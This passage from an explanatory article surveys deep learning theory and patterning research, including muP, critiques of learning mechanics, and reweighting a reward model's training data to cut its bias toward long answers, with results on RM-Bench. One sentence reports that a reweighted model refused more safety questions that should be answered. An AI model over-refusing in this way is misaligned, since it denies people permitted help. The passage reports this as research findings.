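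Several parts of such a theory already make exact predictions. One concerns the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends as the weights move. If the loss is ½aw², where w is a single weight and a is the curvature, each training step with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5 and w settles towards zero. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5 and w overshoots further at each step. So w settles only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 here. When typical networks train on their full dataset at every step, the curvature in their most sharply bent direction rises to about 2/η and stays there, because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

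Other results describe simplified networks. If researchers remove the non-linear steps from a deep network, they can sometimes work out exactly how it trains, and it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. For networks whose features stay frozen, they can calculate the expected error on new data in advance. But researchers have no theory yet that derives the exponents of the scaling laws from properties of the data and architecture, so they still have to measure them.

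These predictions concern what Simon and colleagues call coarse aggregate statistics, such as the average loss or the overall curvature. They chose this focus because, they argue, a theory as detailed as the system it describes would be useless. Even a complete learning mechanics might therefore, like a scaling law, provide little information about a particular ability.

Simon and colleagues also answer the usual objections. Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory, and Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Others think language models are too complicated, and the reply is that a theory of one component can be useful on its own, as muP is. Simon and colleagues agree that people care most about what a model does, and compare their own work to physics, interpretability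 to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. In response to critics who say the missing piece is a theory of data, they say the field needs both that and a theory like theirs. Some people expect AI to solve the problem first, but Simon and colleagues argue that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems.

### A sceptic's case

LawrenceC, who also helped find the errors in Li's test of obscure facts, makes one of the most detailed criticisms in the LessWrong post *Quick Paper Review*. LawrenceC argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. In LawrenceC's view, the work has mostly explained facts that people had already discovered by experiment. LawrenceC considers muP the main exception, but thinks engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a very simple model. LawrenceC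 also reports that deep learning engineers had not found these theories useful for language models. The criticism most relevant to control over capabilities is that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network".

Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC partly retracted the review. After more reading, LawrenceC concluded that muP came out of years of cumulative work on very wide networks, and that experiments had confirmed predictions from this work. LawrenceC still considers a theory of which features a network learns "far from established".

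Commenters on that post also raised doubts about singular learning theory, and therefore about patterning. The theory describes an idealised learner that gives every setting of the weights a probability, while ordinary training adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce error. One critic guessed that the quantities that are decisive in the theory matter only with much more data than networks need to generalise. A defender expects the probabilities to govern where training tends to end up, but agrees that this hasn't yet been shown. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the idealised learner and ordinary training a hypothesis, and their bracket results are some evidence for it.

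### The missing links

To solve the inverse problem in general, researchers would have to link training data to internal structure, structure to ability, and small models to large ones.

#### From data to structure

Patterning measures how data affect a structure that has already formed. No theory predicts, from a body of text alone, which structures a network will form. In a 2016 experiment, which LawrenceC recounts in *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and one network learned to give the assigned label for 95.2 percent of its training images. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, can learn real categories or memorise meaningless ones, depending on the labels. A theory of what a network will learn therefore has to include the data as well as the network and the learning rule.

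The theorist who wrote *thoughts on learning mechanics* is sympathetic to the programme, and thinks that researchers already know the basic laws of training but have no satisfying theory of data. The closest attempt this writer knows of is the single-index model, in which the answer depends on the input x only through one weighted sum,

y = g(w·x)

where w is a fixed list of weights and g is some function. Researchers can calculate how the choice of g affects the difficulty of finding w. As in the problem of three switches out of fifty, a few relevant directions lie hidden in a long input. Ordinary text has no such known formula.

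#### From structure to ability

Induction is an unusually easy case because researchers know which attention heads produce it. For most abilities, engineers would not know which structure to target.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, got round this problem by aiming at test results instead. They trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. A reward model is a network that scores answers, and it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning when no program can check the answers. Such models tend to prefer long or heavily formatted answers, partly because the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in open datasets.

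The researchers tested the model on RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The longer or more formatted answer is the correct one in the easy pairs and the wrong one in the hard pairs, while in the normal pairs the two match in style. The researchers measured how each training pair affected the loss on each group, then solved for weights on the training pairs that would make the model worse on the easy pairs and better on the hard ones. They retrained the model on the reweighted data with five seeds. A second version used 15 finer targets, which also separated subjects such as code and chat.

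| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2, a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. But its accuracy on the normal pairs, the best test of whether it can recognise a correct answer, hardly changed. The reweighting mainly changed which cues the model used, and there is little sign that it made the model better at recognising correct answers.

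Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, researchers can trace the method's side effects. The version with three targets did much worse on some safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs, confirmed it with a further experiment, and used what they learned to design the 15 targets.

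#### From small models to large ones

The weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without any new measurements. They partly worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is the best evidence so far that engineers can use a small model to decide how to change the data for a larger one. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data, not only the model they came from.

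Internal structures seem to carry over less completely. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to pick out groups of text in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. They report that half of these groups matched features that other researchers had found, using a different method, in a Pythia model with 70 million. The match could be partial because the models differ in size or because the methods differ.

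Wang and Murfet expect their measurements to take less computation, relative to training, in larger models. The computation for measuring a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to a model's size, much more slowly than the computation for training. This advantage disappears if engineers want to reweight all the training data, because the number of examples to measure then grows too. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

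Transfer between sizes is hardest for abilities that appear only in larger models. Wang and colleagues found a preference for long answers in reward models of every size they tested, so researchers can measure it in a small one. But according to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a network's response to a pattern in the data grows as the network forms structure specialised for that pattern. In a model too small to have formed that structure, the link between data and structure would be close to zero, and the formula would give either an enormous change in the data or none. Researchers would instead have to target an earlier step in the ability's development, if they know of one, such as the previous-token head that forms before induction.
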